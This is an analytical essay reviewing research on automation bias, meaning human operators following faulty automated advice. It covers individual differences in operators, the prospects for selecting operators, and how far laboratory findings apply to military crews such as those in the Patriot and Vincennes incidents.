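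Experiments usually find that people vary in how often they follow a faulty aid. Skitka's students ranged from one who followed no wrong directives to the 23% who followed all six. *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016) found a similarly wide spread among 40 students and 42 adults aged 65 to 75, who did a version of Rovira's battlefield task with aids that were 80% reliable. When the aid was wrong, both groups chose the best pairing 44% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. Each person had up to 16 of these trials, so if everyone had been equally likely to catch an error, chance would have produced a standard deviation of only about 12 points.

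Researchers have been slow to study these differences. Szalma (2009), in *Individual differences in human technology interaction*, argues that human-factors research has mostly looked for mechanisms common to everyone and has not identified why people vary.

### The gene experiment

Parasuraman and colleagues ran their 2012 command task, in which people matched artillery units to enemy units, to test whether a gene could explain some of the variation in automation bias. The gene, DBH, controls the enzyme dopamine beta hydroxylase, which converts dopamine into norepinephrine. Both chemicals carry signals in the prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. The researchers expected people with low enzyme activity, and so more dopamine relative to norepinephrine, to cope better with an imperfect aid.

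They genotyped 795 people at two points in the gene, then chose 50 with the combination of variants that should give the lowest enzyme activity and 50 with the combination that should give the highest.

| Average accuracy | Low enzyme activity | High enzyme activity |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 83.9% | 82.5% |
| Aid that was always right | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| 80% reliable aid, right advice | 90.8% | 90.6% |
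| 80% reliable aid, wrong advice | 86.5% | 75.4% |

Over the 40 failure trials, people in the high-activity group made about ten errors each and people in the low-activity group about five. The high-activity group did about seven points worse with wrong advice than when working alone. The low-activity group did slightly better with wrong advice than with no aid, perhaps because they had practised more by then.

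When the advice was wrong, the low-activity group also clicked to check the distances more than twice as often as the other group. When it was right, both groups checked equally rarely. Participants could not know in advance which recommendations were wrong, so the low-activity group must have noticed something odd on the map before clicking. They were probably better at reading the map while a recommendation was on the screen, which led them to check more often.

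The main reason to doubt the result is the size of the effect. On failure trials, genotype accounted for 12% of the variation in accuracy and 48% of the variation in checking. Behavioural traits usually depend on a very large number of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Comparing two extreme groups exaggerates a gene's importance in the whole population, but 48% is still hard to believe for two variants of one gene. The published statistics are also inconsistent. One test implies that the standard deviation between people in accuracy on failure trials was about 15 points, while two others imply no more than about 8.

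Studies of this type, which pick a plausible gene and compare a modest number of people, have often failed to replicate. In 2012, Christopher Chabris and colleagues tried to replicate published links between 12 gene variants and general intelligence, using nearly 10,000 people. They expected 10 to 15 of their 32 tests to be significant, but only one was. Parasuraman and colleagues mention that associations between mental abilities and COMT, another gene that affects dopamine, proved weak and inconsistent. They say larger replications are needed before anyone considers using genes to select operators. They also had no memory scores for their participants, so they could not test whether working memory explained the difference. Unless a much larger sample gives the same result, the experiment is weak evidence that DBH affects automation bias.

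### Working memory

Working memory is a more promising explanation and much easier to measure. In a common test, people solve simple sums while trying to remember a series of letters in order.

In a 2010 experiment by de Visser and others, cited by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with greater working-memory capacity made better use of automation in a simulated air-defense task. *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020), a review for the US Air Force, cites this experiment and three later papers in which working memory predicted performance with automation in a simulator. In one of the later papers, on supervising several drones, working-memory capacity also influenced how badly a heavy task load and poor-quality messages affected people.

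McKendrick, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *Team performance in networked supervisory control of unmanned air vehicles*, tested two-person teams in simulated air defense, using an aid that had three levels of reliability. A team's average spatial working memory, which holds locations and movements, predicted performance better than the study's other measures of team memory did.

These findings are mostly about overall performance. Someone who can keep track of many aircraft should do better with a good aid, a bad aid or no aid, so the findings don't show that such a person is less prone to automation bias. *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin, 2016) addresses bias more directly. The researchers varied the degree of automation and whether the aid was right. Wrong advice from the more automated aids hurt people with low working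 memory most, and these people also trusted the aid more. This would make sense if working out the answer takes them more effort, because they would then have more to gain by accepting a recommendation.

Leidheiser did not find the same link. The experiment compared an information aid, which listed the distances for all nine possible pairings, with a decision aid, which ranked the best three. Among the older adults, working memory explained 18% of the variation in accuracy with the information aid and 11% with the decision aid. It did not significantly predict the students' accuracy with either aid. After controlling for age, it explained only about 1% of the variation in a measure of complacency with the decision aid.

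The complacency measure was poor, though. It added the difference in accuracy between right-advice and wrong-advice trials to the difference in decision time. Decision times barely differed, so including them probably added mostly noise. Leidheiser also acknowledges that the findings do not rule out a role for working memory. Because both aids were 80% reliable, the experiment can't show whether working memory capacity matters more when an aid is more or less reliable than that.

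Working-memory tests may predict these results because they also measure attention control, the ability to keep attention on a goal and ignore distractions. Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022), in *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, argue that attention control is the more important ability. They cite a study of 396 people in which the strong link between working memory and reasoning was no longer significant once the researchers took attention control into account. Attention control plausibly matters for automation bias because an operator has to keep examining the evidence after a recommendation has made it tempting to stop. Some support comes from the Army's gunner experiment, where people who rated their own attentional control highly depended less on the aid's cues.

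### Personality, attitudes and experience

Szalma and Taylor (2011), in *Individual Differences In Response To Automation*, had 161 students look for threats in a simulation of an uncrewed ground vehicle. The students watched two or four displays, with automation that was 75% or 95% reliable. Szalma and Taylor also measured the students' Big Five personality traits. Students who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset, performed worse in some conditions. The effects of the traits generally depended on features of the task, such as the number of displays. The study tested five traits across several conditions and many measures of performance, workload and stress, so some of the links probably arose by chance. A trait whose effect changes with the number of displays would also be hard to use for choosing operators.

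Stephanie Merritt and colleagues turned Dzindolet's "perfect automation" schema into a questionnaire. It measures high expectations of automated systems and, separately, all-or-none thinking, such as the belief that a system that makes one error is broken. According to Brady and colleagues, all-or-none thinkers start with more trust and lose it more steeply after errors. In a study of fighter pilots, high expectations predicted trust in a system that automatically prevents collisions with the ground, but all-or-none thinking did not. Merritt also found that people's mood while using an aid predicted how much they trusted and relied on it, though mood can change too quickly for armed forces to select people by it.

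Attitudes to machines do not always match behaviour. Leidheiser's older participants scored higher than the students on a complacency questionnaire (46.8 against 43.1), but they were just as accurate when the aid was wrong. The older participants had 20 seconds per trial and the students had 10, which may have hidden a difference. A 2005 experiment by Ho, Wheatley and Scialfa found that older adults depended more than younger ones on an imperfect aid for managing medication. Few military operators are over 65, so this research is weak evidence about age differences within a crew.

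People who play a lot of video games tend to perform better with automated systems, but Brady and colleagues say nobody understands why. Games may train useful skills, or people who already have those skills may enjoy games more. A 2018 meta-analysis they cite found only low correlations between skill at video games and mental abilities, and no evidence that playing improves those abilities.

Job experience seems to reduce automation bias when it makes people better at judging the evidence, but it does not eliminate the bias. It may have helped the West Point cadets in this way, whereas their knowledge of AI did not significantly predict how often they followed wrong advice.

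### Could an armed force select less biased operators?

McKendrick and colleagues suggest selecting operators and teams by their spatial working memory, and Burgoyne and Engle (2020) write that tests of attention control "show great promise" for selecting personnel. *Personnel selection, training could mitigate effects of cognitive lock-up in automation operators* (2016) describes research linking working memory and sustained attention to a different problem, cognitive lock-up, in which an operator concentrates longer on a first failure than on later ones.

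Brady and colleagues pooled earlier studies to estimate how strongly such abilities are related to performance with automation. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the correlations they found, assuming that test scores and performance are both normally distributed.

| Measure | Correlation with performance | Variation explained | Top-half scorers who would also perform in the top half |
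|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial ability | 0.52 | 27% | 67% |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 18% | 64% |
| Self-rated attentional control | 0.33 | 11% | 61% |

Choosing people at random would put 50% in the last column. These correlations are respectable for a selection test, but more than a third of the people who passed a working-memory test would still perform below average. Most of the underlying studies were small, and Brady and colleagues note that the studies' findings varied.

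The correlations are also with overall performance, which depends mostly on the trials where the aid is right. Even if the 0.43 correlation for working memory held on failure trials, rejecting the lower-scoring half of candidates would raise average accuracy on those trials only from 44% to about 55%, given the spread in Leidheiser's experiment. In Manzey's experiment, letting people see an aid fail early reduced their later errors. That result comes from few people and a different task, but it is a reason to try training before screening candidates.

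A working memory test might add little to the entrance exams that armed forces already use. Working memory is closely related to general mental ability, which is among the strongest predictors of performance in most jobs. Brady and colleagues could not find studies relating general mental ability to performance with automation, so their results leave open whether a memory test would improve on an ordinary entrance exam. Correlations also tend to shrink among people who have already passed such an exam, because they differ less from one another.

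A more direct method would be to give candidates a simulated task with planted errors and count how many they catch. Judging by the spread in Leidheiser's results, 16 failure trials would be enough to rank people fairly consistently within a session. The score would have to penalise candidates for rejecting good advice, or the test would favour people who distrust every recommendation. It would also have to predict how the same people behave months later with a different aid. Leidheiser tested each person only once, on a single task, so the experiment offers no evidence on whether it would.

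Designers could instead adapt the automation to the operator. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) suggests dividing tasks between person and machine according to the operator's traits, likely errors and preferences. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) tested a simpler version that needs no personality or memory test. Participants supervised a drone and a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for units that changed position. In one condition target-recognition software was always on, and in another it came on only when a participant was missing too many of these changes. Both conditions improved on working by hand, and the adaptive one improved change detection and reduced workload more. These measures don't show whether people noticed the software's mistakes. An aid that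 switches on when an operator is struggling could increase automation bias, because it would offer recommendations when the operator has the least attention available to check them.

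## How far do laboratory results apply to operators in combat?

Using a simulated task with planted errors to choose operators assumes that people treat an automated aid in combat much as they do in a simulator. So does using these experiments to design a weapon system or explain an accident. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice can cause errors, but much weaker evidence of how often it would do so in a missile battery, where nearly every condition is different. Some differences should make errors more common and others less common, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

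### Do professionals make the same mistakes?

Most participants are students with a few minutes to a few hours of training. Experienced operators should catch more wrong advice, because they can judge the evidence better and know what a normal situation looks like. But they have also seen their equipment work far more often than students have, which gives them more reason to stop checking it. Experience could therefore raise or lower the error rate.

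Airline pilots also show automation bias. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of airliners with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights that gave them opportunities for omission and commission errors. Some pilots made these errors. When describing how they had decided, pilots were also likely to "remember" cues that they had expected but that had never appeared. An investigator who asks a missile crew what it checked before firing could likewise get sincere but false answers.

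In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) had twelve professional pilots steer a simulated aircraft along a set path, watch lights and gauges for faults, and look for targets on the ground. The targets were cubes, spheres and pyramids, and each shape required a different weapon. In one six-minute trial, the computer found and identified the targets and the pilot fired. In another, the computer also fired. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last of the six targets in each trial. After the fully automated trial, Hancock asked the pilots how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, and only one pilot failed to notice the mistake.

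Hancock suggests that much of what researchers believe about automation may come from "transient effects" in people who are not professionals. This experiment supports that idea only weakly. Hancock had told the pilots to expect the question, so they had a reason to watch each weapon. The shapes were easy to tell apart and appeared about once a minute. With one miss among twelve pilots, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as about 38%. No students did the same task for comparison, and the pilots' flying time ranged from under 100 hours to 5,500.

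Research on explainable AI, meaning systems that show reasons for their recommendations, allows a broader comparison. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks unlike their normal work. The three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs.

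The pattern is suggestive, but the count is inconsistent, since the three groups that found bias add up to ten studies, not nine. Experts are hard to recruit, so studies of them are often small and more likely to miss a real effect. The experts also differed from the online workers in knowledge, motivation and task. Ziadeh and Knoche emphasise motivation. If they are right, operators who care about the result should do better than laboratory volunteers even on unfamiliar problems. If knowledge matters more, that advantage may disappear when an enemy does something new.

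Experts can follow an aid's wrong advice even when doing their own job. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. Their accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with AI. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, a little under two scans in every hundred, to automation bias. The AI still prevented far more errors than it caused.

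### Rare failures and missing evidence

Frequent failures keep laboratory participants wary, so operators whose system is almost always right probably miss a larger share of its errors. Experiments with a single failure after a run of successes only partly test this, because the runs last hours rather than months.

Experimenters also make sure that participants can find out when the advice is wrong. Kahn and colleagues left the harder aircraft trials out of their measure of automation bias for this reason, but operators in combat also have to decide such cases.

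As an invented example, suppose a system gives 100 wrong "hostile" labels, and operators reject 80% of wrong labels when they have evidence against them. In a laboratory, where that evidence is always on the screen, they would accept 20. In a war, the evidence might be available for only 40 of the labels. Operators would accept 8 of those and probably all of the other 60. They would make 68 wrong decisions, more than three times as many as in the laboratory, but only 8 would be automation bias. A better sensor would prevent many of the other 60, but training operators to be sceptical would not.

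Getting the available evidence may also take effort, such as a radio call to another unit. Rejecting a label usually takes one click in a laboratory, but an officer may have to justify it to a superior while the aircraft gets closer. *Bias in the Loop*, a 2026 experiment on AI suggestions, tested a mild version of this added effort. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they flagged an AI error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. In this respect, laboratory results probably understate automation bias in combat.

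### Does a second person help?

Most participants work alone, while a warship's air-defense team has several people watching the same tracks. A second person should reduce errors if both check the advice independently. But in Skitka's second study, 48 pairs of students made about as many errors of both kinds as 48 students working alone. This appears to be the experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published as a journal article in 2000.

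Across all conditions, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54%). If two people each independently had a 54% chance of accepting a directive and either could stop it, they would together follow about 29%, or fewer than two of the six. With 48 pairs, the experiment would very probably have detected a drop that large, so the second person was far from an independent check.

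One reason may be that the second student was busy, with 75 multiplication problems to solve besides helping to monitor the gauges and map. Another may be that people tend to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an experiment in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone. A companion study at NASA found that pairs of professional pilots also made automation bias errors, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

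Student pairs who have just met may be a poor model of a crew that has trained together for months. Such a crew could assign one person to always check the raw data, but it could also become used to agreeing with the system. No experiment seems to have deliberately given established military crews wrong automated advice and compared their responses with those of individuals.

Real crews also work under a commander and a set of rules. In their 2024 brief on automation bias, Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with Aegis, a Navy air-defense system with similar capabilities. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and critics said that crew training relied on rote drills. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify a track and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail. A commander could reduce errors by asking for the evidence or increase them by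 demanding speed. The West Point paper recommends team-based laboratory experiments on what happens when standing procedures call for too much trust in an algorithm.

### Stakes and accountability

Laboratory participants know that nobody will die if they are wrong. If this makes them careless, experiments overstate the error rate in combat. Researchers cannot reproduce those stakes, but they can hold participants accountable for their decisions.

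Making people accountable has had mixed results. When Mosier and colleagues tried it with airline pilots, it did not significantly affect their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other cues and less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had also studied people who felt accountable, in two groups of participants, in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Skitka's student participants who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors (r = 0.66) and more omission errors (r = 0.44).

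These correlations do not show that accountability reduces errors. Careful people may both check more and feel more responsible, and someone who has followed the aid all session may conclude afterwards that it was responsible. Experiments that assign accountability at random are better evidence, but their results conflict. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not held accountable. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, emphasising to people that the final decision was theirs did not help.

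Operators in combat probably feel more responsible than volunteers in an experiment, which should make them check more. Their decisions also depend on which errors they expect to be blamed for. An officer who fears blame for letting a missile through has a reason to accept a "hostile" label, while one who fears blame for killing a friendly crew has a reason to doubt it. Following the system may also be easier to defend afterwards than overruling it. Higher stakes could therefore make operators try harder and still lead to more wrong engagements.

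### Fatigue and fear

Experiments that give participants wrong advice rarely last more than a couple of hours, and they usually use rested participants. Operators on a long watch with few real threats probably check less as they tire, so fatigue should raise the error rate. Experiments on time pressure are not a substitute for experiments on fatigue, because hurried people and tired people can fail in different ways.

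The effect of fear is harder to predict. It may make operators quicker to accept "hostile" labels, which would increase commission errors, and quicker to reject "civilian" labels, even correct ones. The USS Vincennes was already fighting Iranian vessels when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. According to Kahn and colleagues' brief, the crew rejected the correct civilian identification and reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. Experimenters can put participants under stress in simulations but cannot ethically make them believe they are about to die.

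### Was West Point the first military evidence?

Researchers have tested how service members respond to imperfect aids since at least 1994, and the Australian experiment with labelled video took place about eight months before the West Point survey by Kahn and colleagues. The experiments measured different things, but the claim that the survey provides the "first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population" is too broad.

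| Experiment | Participants | What it measured | Comparison without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Maio and Becker | 12 Apache aviators | Vehicles missed, including those the software had not marked | Searching by hand |
| Daly | 40 officers and officer cadets | Recommendations accepted after a warning about a cyberattack | None |
| St John and colleagues | 27 Navy users | Responses to threats when software dimmed some aircraft | Ordinary display |
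| Reiner and colleagues | 28 soldiers | Readiness to call a target hostile when software had marked it | Same task without the software |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | 81 Australian cadets | Correct decisions to fire with right and wrong labels | Clips without labels |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | Correct answers abandoned for wrong advice | Each cadet's own first answer |

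Daly's thesis measured dependence rather than automation bias, because the recommendations in the experiment were no worse after the warning. The Apache simulation came close to testing omission errors. The Australian experiment tested commission errors directly, and its null result is still evidence about them.

Of the experiments in the table, only the West Point survey recorded what each cadet thought before the advice arrived, and only it compared cadets with civilians on the same task. It is therefore the clearest measurement among them of military participants abandoning a correct judgment.

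It is less clear that the survey's results apply to operators. The cadets were about 23 on average and were not yet officers. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and it could not measure omission errors because cadets could not act without a prompt. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services and officers later in their careers. The Apache aviators in the 1994 experiment were already doing the job, so in that respect the experiment is closer to combat.

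### Can experiments explain a real shootdown?

In 2003, Patriot batteries in Iraq misclassified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In a 2004 paper on time-critical decision aids, Cummings treats the shootdowns as a case of automation bias, arguing that because people in laboratories approve the recommendations of unreliable systems, it is not surprising that Patriot operators under the stress of combat did not veto the computer's solution.

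To show that automation bias caused the error, an investigator would need to know that the operators had evidence against the classification, that they would have held fire without the classification, and that they were not simply following their orders and training. The public record is weak on all three points. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found a chain of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues' brief, the review criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. If a display hid the evidence, the operators could not have ignored it. If doctrine told them to trust the system, their commanders' decision may explain the error better than bias in their own judgment.

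Saying that operators failed to veto engagements is also incomplete. In some of the incidents, Kahn and colleagues write, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. This makes the laboratory evidence more relevant, because most experiments also ask people to approve a recommendation before it is carried out.

Even with good evidence on those points, laboratory rates would not show how likely it is that the aid caused a particular error. Suppose crews fire on a certain kind of friendly track with probability p₁ when the system labels it hostile and p₀ when they see the same data without a label. If the wrong label never prevents a mistake, the share of errors that it causes is

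(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

In Manzey's first experiment, error rates were 43% with an aid and 7% without one, so the aid caused about five in six of the aided group's errors. Nobody knows either rate for Patriot crews. If they would have fired on 10% of friendly tracks with a hostile label and 8% without one, the label caused one error in five, but if the rates were 10% and 1%, it caused nine in ten.

Cummings's argument can be reasonably defended. Accidents have no control group, so investigators always have to apply general knowledge to single cases. Experiments have shown that wrong advice misleads students and professionals across very different tasks. Patriot combined several conditions that make this more likely, including a successful record, a system that recommended action, very little time and training that did not emphasise judgment. Claiming that automation bias probably contributed requires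 much less evidence than claiming it was the main cause. The practical advice is also fairly safe, because clearer displays and better training in judging tracks would help even if the real problem was the display or the drills.

This defence works for a claim that automation bias contributed to an accident, but the same research also describes algorithm aversion. It can therefore explain both the Patriot crews who believed a system that was wrong and the Vincennes crew that disbelieved one that was right. An explanation that fits either outcome is of little use unless it predicts which one to expect. Kahn and colleagues' comparison of the two services offers such a prediction, since the Army favoured the system's decisions and the Navy favoured its sailors'. But it rests on a few disasters, 15 years apart, in different wars. It would be more convincing with data on how often each service's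 crews overruled their systems, rightly or wrongly, when no disaster followed.

### A study that would settle more

A better study would use crews who operate the system and put rare errors into their normal simulator training, without telling them which sessions contained one. Some crews would see a friendly track wrongly labeled "hostile". Others would see the same track and sensor data with no label, which would show how often crews make the mistake unaided. The researchers would also need some correctly labeled tracks, because otherwise a crew that rejected every label would appear to make no mistakes.

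The main obstacle to such a study is the number of crews it would need. Suppose crews fire on 30% of wrongly labelled tracks and on 10% of the same tracks without a label. If each crew saw one such track, the study would need about 62 crews in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Navy's test of its decision-support prototype had eight teams in total. Spreading the study over a year would help, because 31 crews that each met one planted track every three months would provide the same 124 trials. Repeated trials from the same crew are not fully independent, so the study would need somewhat more than 124.

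The software should log which items of data operators open and how long they spend on each, since Manzey's students often opened the right readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Eye tracking in the simulator would help separate operators who never looked at the evidence from those who looked and discounted it. Researchers could also give some crews an automatic default mode and others a manual one, to test whether the Army's and Navy's different approaches lead to different errors.

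Crews expect surprises in a simulator, so they may check more there than on an ordinary watch. An armed force could measure this by logging the same data on its operational systems as in the simulator. If crews examined the data behind 90% of "hostile" labels in the simulator but only 40% on watch, the simulator results would overstate how carefully crews check labels on watch. The operational logs should also record every label that later proved wrong, including those that operators rejected. Without those cases, nobody can work out how often crews catch the system's mistakes.
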